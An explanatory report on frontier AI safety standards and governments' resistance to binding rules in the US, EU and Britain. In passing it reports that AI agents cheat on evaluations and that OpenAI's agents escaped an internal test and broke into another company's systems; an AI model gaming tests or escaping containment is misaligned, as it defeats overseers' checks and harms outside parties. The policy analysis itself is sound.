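# Whether safety standards for frontier AI can keep pace when governments resist regulation as red tape

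## What a frontier AI safety standard is and who writes one

Safety standards for frontier AI are written rules about what a developer must do, or show, before one of the most capable AI models counts as acceptably safe. For example, a company may discover that its newly trained model is good at finding flaws in software, a skill that defenders could use to repair their systems and attackers could use to break into a hospital or a bank. Someone then has to decide which tests the company should run, what results would be too dangerous, and which safeguards would be enough for release. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the company itself still largely decides. It is unclear whether anyone else can set these rules as fast as the models change, especially where governments regard binding rules as red tape.

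A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most capable" is difficult to write into law, several statutes use training computation as a proxy and set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues instead defined a frontier model by its potential danger, as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use and suggested computation as a first filter, but warned that a fixed threshold would need revision because better data or better algorithms can also produce a leading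 model.

The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues cite a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a system may well need rules, but more targeted ones than those for frontier AI.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. A safety standard is a written, checkable statement of what a developer must do or show for a model to count as acceptably safe. A promise to release models responsibly is not a standard, because no outsider could establish that the developer had broken it.

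### Standard, framework, code and statute

Public debate often confuses four kinds of document. A technical standard comes from a standards body and describes a procedure in enough detail that two laboratories could follow it and compare results. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A statute is a law, and a code of practice for frontier AI explains how companies can meet duties that a law states only in general terms. The EU has such a code for general-purpose models.

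Suppose that all four contained the same requirement, a test for cyber capability before release. The wordings below are illustrations, not quotations.

| Document | How the requirement might read | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | "Run the model on the listed tasks, with these tools and this number of attempts, and record the scores." | The developer, or a certification body that it pays | Loss of the certificate |
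| Frontier safety framework | "We will test every major model for cyber capability and add safeguards if it reaches our high level." | The developer, and outside evaluators if it invites them | Criticism; the developer may also rewrite the policy |
| Code of practice | "Signatories will assess cyber risk by current best methods and report the result to the regulator." | The regulator that oversees the law behind the code | The signatory must show by some other route that it complies with the law |
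| Statute | "No developer shall release a covered model without assessing whether it could materially assist a cyberattack." | A regulator, a public prosecutor or a court | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

These documents depend on one another. Legislators rarely know how many attempts a cyber test should include, and any number they fixed in a statute would soon be wrong, so laws tend to state the duty and leave the method to a standard or a code. A standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a customer requires it. A statute can also turn a framework from a voluntary commitment (a public promise that no statute requires) into one a prosecutor can enforce, by obliging the developer to publish a framework and follow it. A company that says it "follows a safety standard" may mean any of these kinds of document.

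### Threshold, test and response

A standard, whatever document it appears in, needs a threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a required response. In the cyber case, the threshold might be that the model can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The test would specify a set of simulated networks, a fixed number of attempts, an agreed set of tools, and a rule for what counts as a break-in. If the model reached the threshold, the developer might have to limit access to vetted users, filter out requests for attacks, or hold the release.

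A standard needs a test so that developers don't each decide for themselves whether their models have crossed the threshold, and a required response so that they aren't free to ignore the result. The minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed consist mostly of tests and responses: risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew where the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" lay.

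The test is the hardest part of a standard because it depends on a science that is still young, whereas people can settle a threshold by argument and a response by law. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Burke, 2026) describes how the US road-safety regulator seats dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the measurements and prescribes national standards. The wall is the same for every car, and engineers know what they are measuring. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text as input, and what it can do varies with the wording of the request, the software tools available and any further training. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, and that new techniques can strengthen a model after its release. A test that was sound when it was run may therefore understate what the same model can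 do a few months later.

Even a well-built test supports weaker conclusions than people tend to assume. If evaluators give a model 100 independent attempts at an attack and it fails every time, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3 per cent (for n failures in a row, the upper limit is roughly 3/n). At a success rate of 3 per cent, a million attempts by attackers would produce 30,000 successes. Running more attempts lowers the limit but makes the test more expensive. The calculation also holds only if the test resembles what attackers will actually try, and nobody can be sure of that with a new model.

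Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, add a further difficulty. In HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says that earlier testing methods looked only at the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked the flight, and so missed errors along the way. The article adds that the US government lacks a standard process for testing how safely agents operate. An agent that broke into a system while completing a permitted task would pass a test that checked only the outcome.

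Some safety engineers think AI developers rely too heavily on testing at the point of release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the simulated bird-strike test is one step among many. They favour the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted this method in 1965. Work on a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues therefore object to a proposal to turn such arguments into fixed standards, which they call "rigid and static".

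Safety cases can keep pace with frontier AI more easily than a fixed list of tests, because a developer can revise the case whenever the model changes. But someone competent has to read the case and be willing to reject it. Otherwise it becomes what the field calls "paper safety", a file that merely justifies a decision already made. A regulator with a small staff may also find an outdated test easier to enforce than a subtle argument. Feakins and colleagues argue from other industries and from method. They cannot point to frontier models that safety cases have made safer, because the practice is too new.

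### Who could write one

Several bodies could write a standard for frontier models or already write parts of one, but none of them has the power to stop a release.

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up in 2017. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on its drafts. Employers generally pay for their experts' time, so the committee has no budget like an agency's. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risk and what records it keeps. Certification bodies can check all this, but a developer could be certified without having an agreed numerical threshold for unacceptable cyber capability.

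In Europe, AI standards are the job of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and electrotechnical matters, which formed a joint committee on AI in 2021. They too depend on experts from industry, academia and national bodies, and they cannot enforce their standards. But unlike ISO's standards, theirs can gain legal force. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's 2023 request for AI standards covered "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

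The United States has traditionally let private bodies write standards, with technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST dates from 1901 and has a long record in encryption and timekeeping, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It publishes voluntary guidance and does not regulate AI. It also runs a consortium, launched with some 200 industry partners, that dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026. One of the consortium's groups prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then enter a process the private sector leads, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

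The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change of name as a turn to a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body. By November 2026 the centre had another new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples do not include loss of control over a model, which Anderljung and colleagues listed among the dangers in 2023, but the wording does not exclude it. The centre's researchers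 also study the tests themselves, including how AI agents cheat on them.

CAISI needs companies' consent to access their models. According to NIST's recruitment notice *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025), leading companies work with the centre "on a voluntary basis", and the president's AI Action Plan assigned it seventeen tasks. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements that let CAISI evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that, by its own count, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By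 November, Burke reports, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with more money. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026. AISI has no policing power, and its relations with developers are voluntary, according to the same column.

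The same column gives the budgets that people usually cite, about £66 million a year for AISI and $10 million for its US counterpart. The US figure is correct, but it is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. NIST received $1.85 billion in all. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives the same $10 million as initial funding for 2024, so the amount has not grown.

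More funding may come in 2027. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, though part of that would pay for grants on the security and location of AI chips. In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST planned to add $17.0 million for AI, including an expansion of CAISI, but its overall request would cut its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

AISI's annual figure of £66 million is less firm. The column also cites a £240 million grant in 2025, which is consistent with that figure if the grant covers between three and four years. Burke's estimate that the US centre has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget suggests the same order of magnitude. AISI's funding has since grown. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million in October 2026, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British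 technology industry's trade association techUK, lists the same sum after the Budget. Both give it as a total, so it can't simply be added to the annual £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) defended the wider security package on the grounds that it gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body funded by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on how to test and secure frontier models, and it gives its members a channel for sharing information about threats. The people who best understand the tests work for those members, which is an advantage in drafting a standard. But the forum does not punish members that ignore its advice, so it is not a self-regulatory organisation,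 an industry body that both writes and enforces its rules. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be another candidate to write standards.

People who see regulation as red tape oppose giving any such body the power to compel, because they believe the lost innovation, delay and paperwork from binding safety rules outweigh the gains in safety. The US Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said "hinders AI innovation", as quoted in The National. CAISI's current mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Anderljung and colleagues agree that overregulation is a danger, but they think voluntary certification, though it may go some way, will probably not go far enough unless a government can penalise developers that fail to comply.

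## How governments have resisted frontier AI rules, and where they have moved

Governments that decline to regulate AI developers usually leave a record of their reasons in votes, orders, letters and ministers' answers. This record is more reliable than campaign speeches, because officials must cite their legal authority when they sign an order, and voters can hold senators accountable for their votes. In the United States, the record is mostly about whether states may write AI rules while Congress has passed none for frontier models. The European Union already had a law and postponed part of it. Britain's governing party promised a law in 2024, but the government had not introduced the bill by early December 2026.

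### The American contest over state laws

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, usually called the moratorium, from President Trump's budget bill. Had it become law, the ban would have displaced state AI laws, because the Constitution gives acts of Congress precedence over conflicting state law. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the ban's supporters and describes it as a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. An earlier draft tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

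The 99-1 margin exaggerates how far the senators agreed. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded Senator Tillis as the only vote against removal, so even Ted Cruz voted to strike his own provision. By then his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, had collapsed. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans disliked the ban because their states already had AI laws they valued and because it put popular internet grants at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, none of which is a frontier safety rule. The vote is good evidence that senators would not block state AI laws for a decade, but it only weakly suggests that they wanted binding standards for the most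 capable models.

Five months later Trump used an executive order to try to get some of what the Senate had refused. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, he cited national and economic security as his reasons and accused his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The fact sheet issued with it, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closer to the red-tape objection, saying that varying state laws make compliance inconsistent and costly.

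The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The conflict argument requires an existing federal rule, and Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models.

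The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold part of those states' funding under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD). This part is the "non-deployment" share, which goes to purposes other than building networks. NT Lakis describes the instruction more cautiously, as one to explore whether the government can withhold such funds. Under a funding condition, a state's law stays in force, but the state loses money for keeping it. It is doubtful that the administration may impose such a condition, because Congress normally sets the conditions on money it grants.

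Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested each of these federal moves. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that the president lacks authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation". His constitutional argument is strong, because a president can enforce federal law and ask a court to strike down a state law but can't create a new national rule by announcing a policy. The order is easier to defend if read as a plan for lawsuits and grant conditions, since it would then displace no state law until a court agrees or a state gives in.

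A state may give in to federal pressure before its bill becomes law. In February 2026 the White House intervened against Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and, for widely used chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan. They would also have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

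On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's frontier AI bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) takes the wording from the technology site The Next Web. The letter had no legal force, but the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate, whose leader had received the letter. Other causes may have contributed. If the White House had only found the bill too burdensome, it could have asked for a higher revenue threshold or a longer reporting deadline. Calling the bill "unfixable" suggests that it objected to the state writing any frontier rules at all.

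On 20 March 2026, the administration published its alternative, a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would displace state law only once Congress passed a statute. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed it and warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA is the main advocate of a single rulebook in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

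There is a serious case for a single national rulebook, because a frontier model is the same product in every state, and a developer facing fifty sets of testing rules might spend effort on reconciling forms that it could have spent on the tests. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that safeguards should grow with the risk, so that software for drafting emails doesn't face the same scrutiny as models with military uses. It concedes that Congress can't write technical requirements fast enough to keep pace with frontier systems, and proposes that Congress set lasting principles and leave test methods to NIST. CCIA's count of bills supports the case for one rulebook less well than it first appears to, because most state AI bills, like the laws that Cantwell defended, have little to do with frontier developers.

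The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, added another theory in July. It voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a state law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never said it should. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is slightly overstated, since an agency's formal regulations can displace state law if Congress has given the agency power to make them. But a policy statement only explains how the agency reads the law, and courts can read it differently.

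| Federal move | How it could displace a state law | Who would have to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | An act of Congress overrides state law | Both houses and the president | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Litigation task force | A court strikes the law down | A judge | No court ruling yet |
| Broadband funding condition | The state repeals or weakens the law to keep the money | The state, and a judge if it sues | Ordered in December 2025 |
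| Letter on Utah's HB 286 | Legislators drop the bill | The legislators | The bill died |
| March 2026 framework | Congress turns it into a statute | Both houses and the president | No statute |
| FTC policy statement | A court accepts the FTC's reading of federal law | A judge | Proposed in July 2026 |

The letter had the weakest legal basis of the entries in the table, but it is the only one that coincided with the defeat of a frontier bill. Colorado's legislature also acted before any court ruled. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. According to EPIC, the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the rewrite, but a threatened law can clearly become weaker without losing in court.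 The pressure did not work in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

Washington's resistance to AI rules has also softened. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI rules for ten years. By June 2026 the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, proposed a three-year pause on state laws about AI development, along with federal duties on transparency and outside audits (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the pause. In November Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, proposed that stricter state laws should survive it. Within seventeen months the leading proposal had gone from a ban on state rules to floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, although none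 of these texts had become law.

The president moved less. His June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit advanced models for government review but expressly rules out a mandatory licence. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By contrast, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that month that the best guarantee of safety is to hold developers liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He also warned that "regulatory capture" by the large laboratories would stop innovation.

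Bessent's remarks suggest that the government does not simply side with the industry. Someone who distrusts the leading developers may oppose licensing for fear that those developers would write the conditions and keep smaller rivals out. Liability is also a form of law, but it applies after the damage, when a court decides whether a developer was careless. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a test before release when a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. A court would also need a standard of reasonable care to judge the developer by.

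### What Europe postponed

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on AI systems used for sensitive purposes, which it calls high-risk, and on the general-purpose models underneath them. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The first date is sixteen months later than the original deadline of August 2026, and the second is twelve months later than the original deadline of August 2027.

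Besides job-screening software, high-risk systems include AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay matters to people these systems misjudge, but it has little effect on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. It also added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The Omnibus therefore does not prove that Europe has given up on frontier regulation, because the delay concerns a different part of the Act.

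The European Commission justified the postponement largely by the late arrival of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models, which had a code of practice instead, went ahead on time. Deregulation therefore doesn't fully explain the delay, although business lobbying for simpler rules pushed in the same direction. When a law relies on standards to explain its duties, a government that wants to enforce them may have to wait until the standards are ready. Late standards also give a reluctant government a respectable reason to delay.

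### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election and made a similar commitment in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. No legislation followed, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give the government a power to make AI safety regulations, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used it by October.

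Ministers spoke of balance and seldom called safety rules red tape. In December 2025 a minister told MPs that the government wanted AI laws to "balance growth and safety", and promoted an "AI growth lab" in which companies could try out products under modified regulations (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a more specific reason in April 2026, when he answered a question about safety assessments for dangerous systems by saying that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, a medical regulator would oversee diagnostic software and a financial regulator would oversee software that approves loans.

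Regulation at the point of use suits those products well because existing regulators know the harms in their own fields, but it suits frontier models badly because a model can do damage before it has any customers. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release whose risks are unacceptable. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the government's approach as focused on growth but credits it with steps to reduce some national security risks.

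At Labour's autumn conference, the minister gave another reason for not legislating. He suggested that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the legal claim to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which is much weaker than a ban. A ban on training in Britain would also not stop people there from using a model trained in California.

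Narayan sounded firmer in a speech in October. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports the speech and a response from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. She said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government was only considering a duty to report incidents, and that duty might fall on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack, rather than on the companies whose models carried it out.

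The same month, with much less publicity, the government tabled a more forceful measure, a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre relies on a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Frontier developers might therefore face testing duties without Parliament debating a frontier AI bill.

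Smith objects partly on democratic grounds, because the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, when members had perhaps one day to examine it. She also argues that Britain, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, needs quick access to American and Chinese models, including to find weaknesses in its own software. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain does depend on foreign models, but a frontier AI law can't explain the British figure, because Britain had none. Other laws or commercial choices must explain it, and how much a testing power would add is unknown.

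The government would not accept emergency shutdown powers. Members of the House of Lords had proposed amendments to the same bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to switch off as a last resort. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office argued that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop others from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. That argument is fair for a model that runs abroad, but less convincing for a British data centre whose AI system is endangering a hospital, where a local shutdown might be exactly what is needed.

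*Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework that a full law would need to fill. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so the criticism can't be attributed to the opposition alone. The table groups the gaps by what each missing rule would do and keeps the committee's numbering.

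| What the missing rule would do | Gaps identified by the committee |
|---|---|
| Decide what is too dangerous | I. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Find out whether a model is too dangerous | II. No statutory power of access to models; III. No independent verification of safety claims; V. No safety evidence required before release |
| Act on the answer | IV. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment; VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment; VIII. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
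| Deal with failures | VI. No mandatory incident reporting; IX. Inadequate liability and redress; X. Weak protection for whistleblowers |

Britain thus has no legal threshold, no guaranteed testing and no power to respond. As the committee points out, the AI Security Institute's voluntary arrangements don't guarantee access to models before release, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

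The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. The separation is useful because developers might be less candid with AISI's researchers if the same institute could fine them. However, the regulator would need people who understand the tests, and these are scarce even at AISI.

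The committee answers the red-tape objection by arguing that safeguards help economic growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI that they don't trust. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan also told MPs that Britain will capture the opportunity only if people adopt AI with trust, but he had not concluded that trust requires a bill. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on regulation. The argument from trust is plausible, but to support it the committee would need evidence that firms held back from AI because there was no safety law and adopted it once there was one.

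The committee acknowledges that jurisdiction is a harder problem. American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, and many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A British regulator could keep a company's service out of the British market, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The committee therefore asks for an international convention alongside domestic law.

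By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was speaking in similar terms. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm. He asked for human control, transparency from developers and independent oversight, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he also offered AISI's help in evaluating companies' models, but his main goal was an agreement among the G20 countries in November 2027. The British government now describes the danger much as its critics do, but it has still not introduced the bill its party promised in 2024.

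### What the midterms can predict

Elections might change these positions faster than argument does. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Few people would have predicted this in July 2025, when senators argued over the moratorium partly as a threat to broadband grants.

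The poll measures only how much the subject mattered to people who voted, not which policies they wanted. It groups AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a building site near her home counts the same as one who fears a cyberattack by a runaway model. Someone who wants fewer data centres in Ohio may have no opinion on whether an outside auditor should check a frontier developer's tests. Polls that ask directly about "regulation" have a related weakness, because most people favour safety when the question mentions no drawbacks, but support tends to fall when it mentions lost jobs or a lead for China.

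Fiefia's success in Utah is similarly ambiguous. Four months after the White House letter, he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, which other legislators will have noticed. But voters may not have chosen him because of HB 286. He had also written a popular-sounding law on moving personal data between social networks, and many other things affect local elections.

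Even with a clear mandate, a binding federal standard would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats have 56. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. The Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Some Republicans may be willing to help, since a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members, has a Republican among its three chairs. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, had not yet accepted Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

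Britain's governing party faced no such obstacle. Labour had put binding regulation in its manifesto, won a large majority and controlled the parliamentary timetable, but more than two years later there was still no bill. Public support may be necessary for a frontier AI law, but it is not enough to produce one or to determine which tests the law should require.

American states may well act before Congress does. In November the Democrats took six more governorships, for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues note that many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. Those promises fall short of frontier safety standards, but the new officials also decide whether, when the Justice Department sues over a state's AI laws, the state defends them or gives way as Colorado did.

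## What theory says about voluntary standards and law

The lack of laws would matter less if developers voluntarily kept to good safety standards. They have some reason to, because a disaster would drive away customers and bring on the regulation they want to avoid. Economists have long studied whether such incentives are strong enough, with much of the work focusing on polluters. The answer depends heavily on what a company loses when it breaks its commitments.

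### Arguments for binding rules

The case for law starts from what economists call an externality, here a harm to people outside a transaction. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards earns revenue from the early launch, but if an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Even a developer that judges the risk correctly will therefore spend less on safety than the people affected would want. Anderljung and colleagues base their call for oversight on such harms and point out that some releases are irreversible. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the internal parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Because a fine cannot recall a copied model, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments may need to license the release of the most dangerous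 models, and perhaps their development, much as the United States requires a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft.

Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that delays a model three months for testing pays for the tests and may also lose customers to rivals that skipped them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that this pressure to move quickly can lead companies to underinvest in safety. A law that binds every developer removes the disadvantage, so a company might sincerely want a rule it would not follow alone.

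A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw, and a developer is most tempted to withdraw it when keeping it means giving something up. For example, a developer that promises never to release a dangerous model gives up nothing until it has built one.

Defenders of voluntary standards reply that reputation fills the gap. Winter and Bullock partly agree, since a catastrophic failure would damage a company's name and invite a regulatory backlash. But reputation works best at keeping companies careful when customers can tell which ones are careless before anything goes wrong. A restaurant's customers can see a dirty kitchen or fall ill the next day, but few buyers of a language model can judge its test results, and the kind of accident they need to worry about may never have happened before.

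### Arguments for holding back

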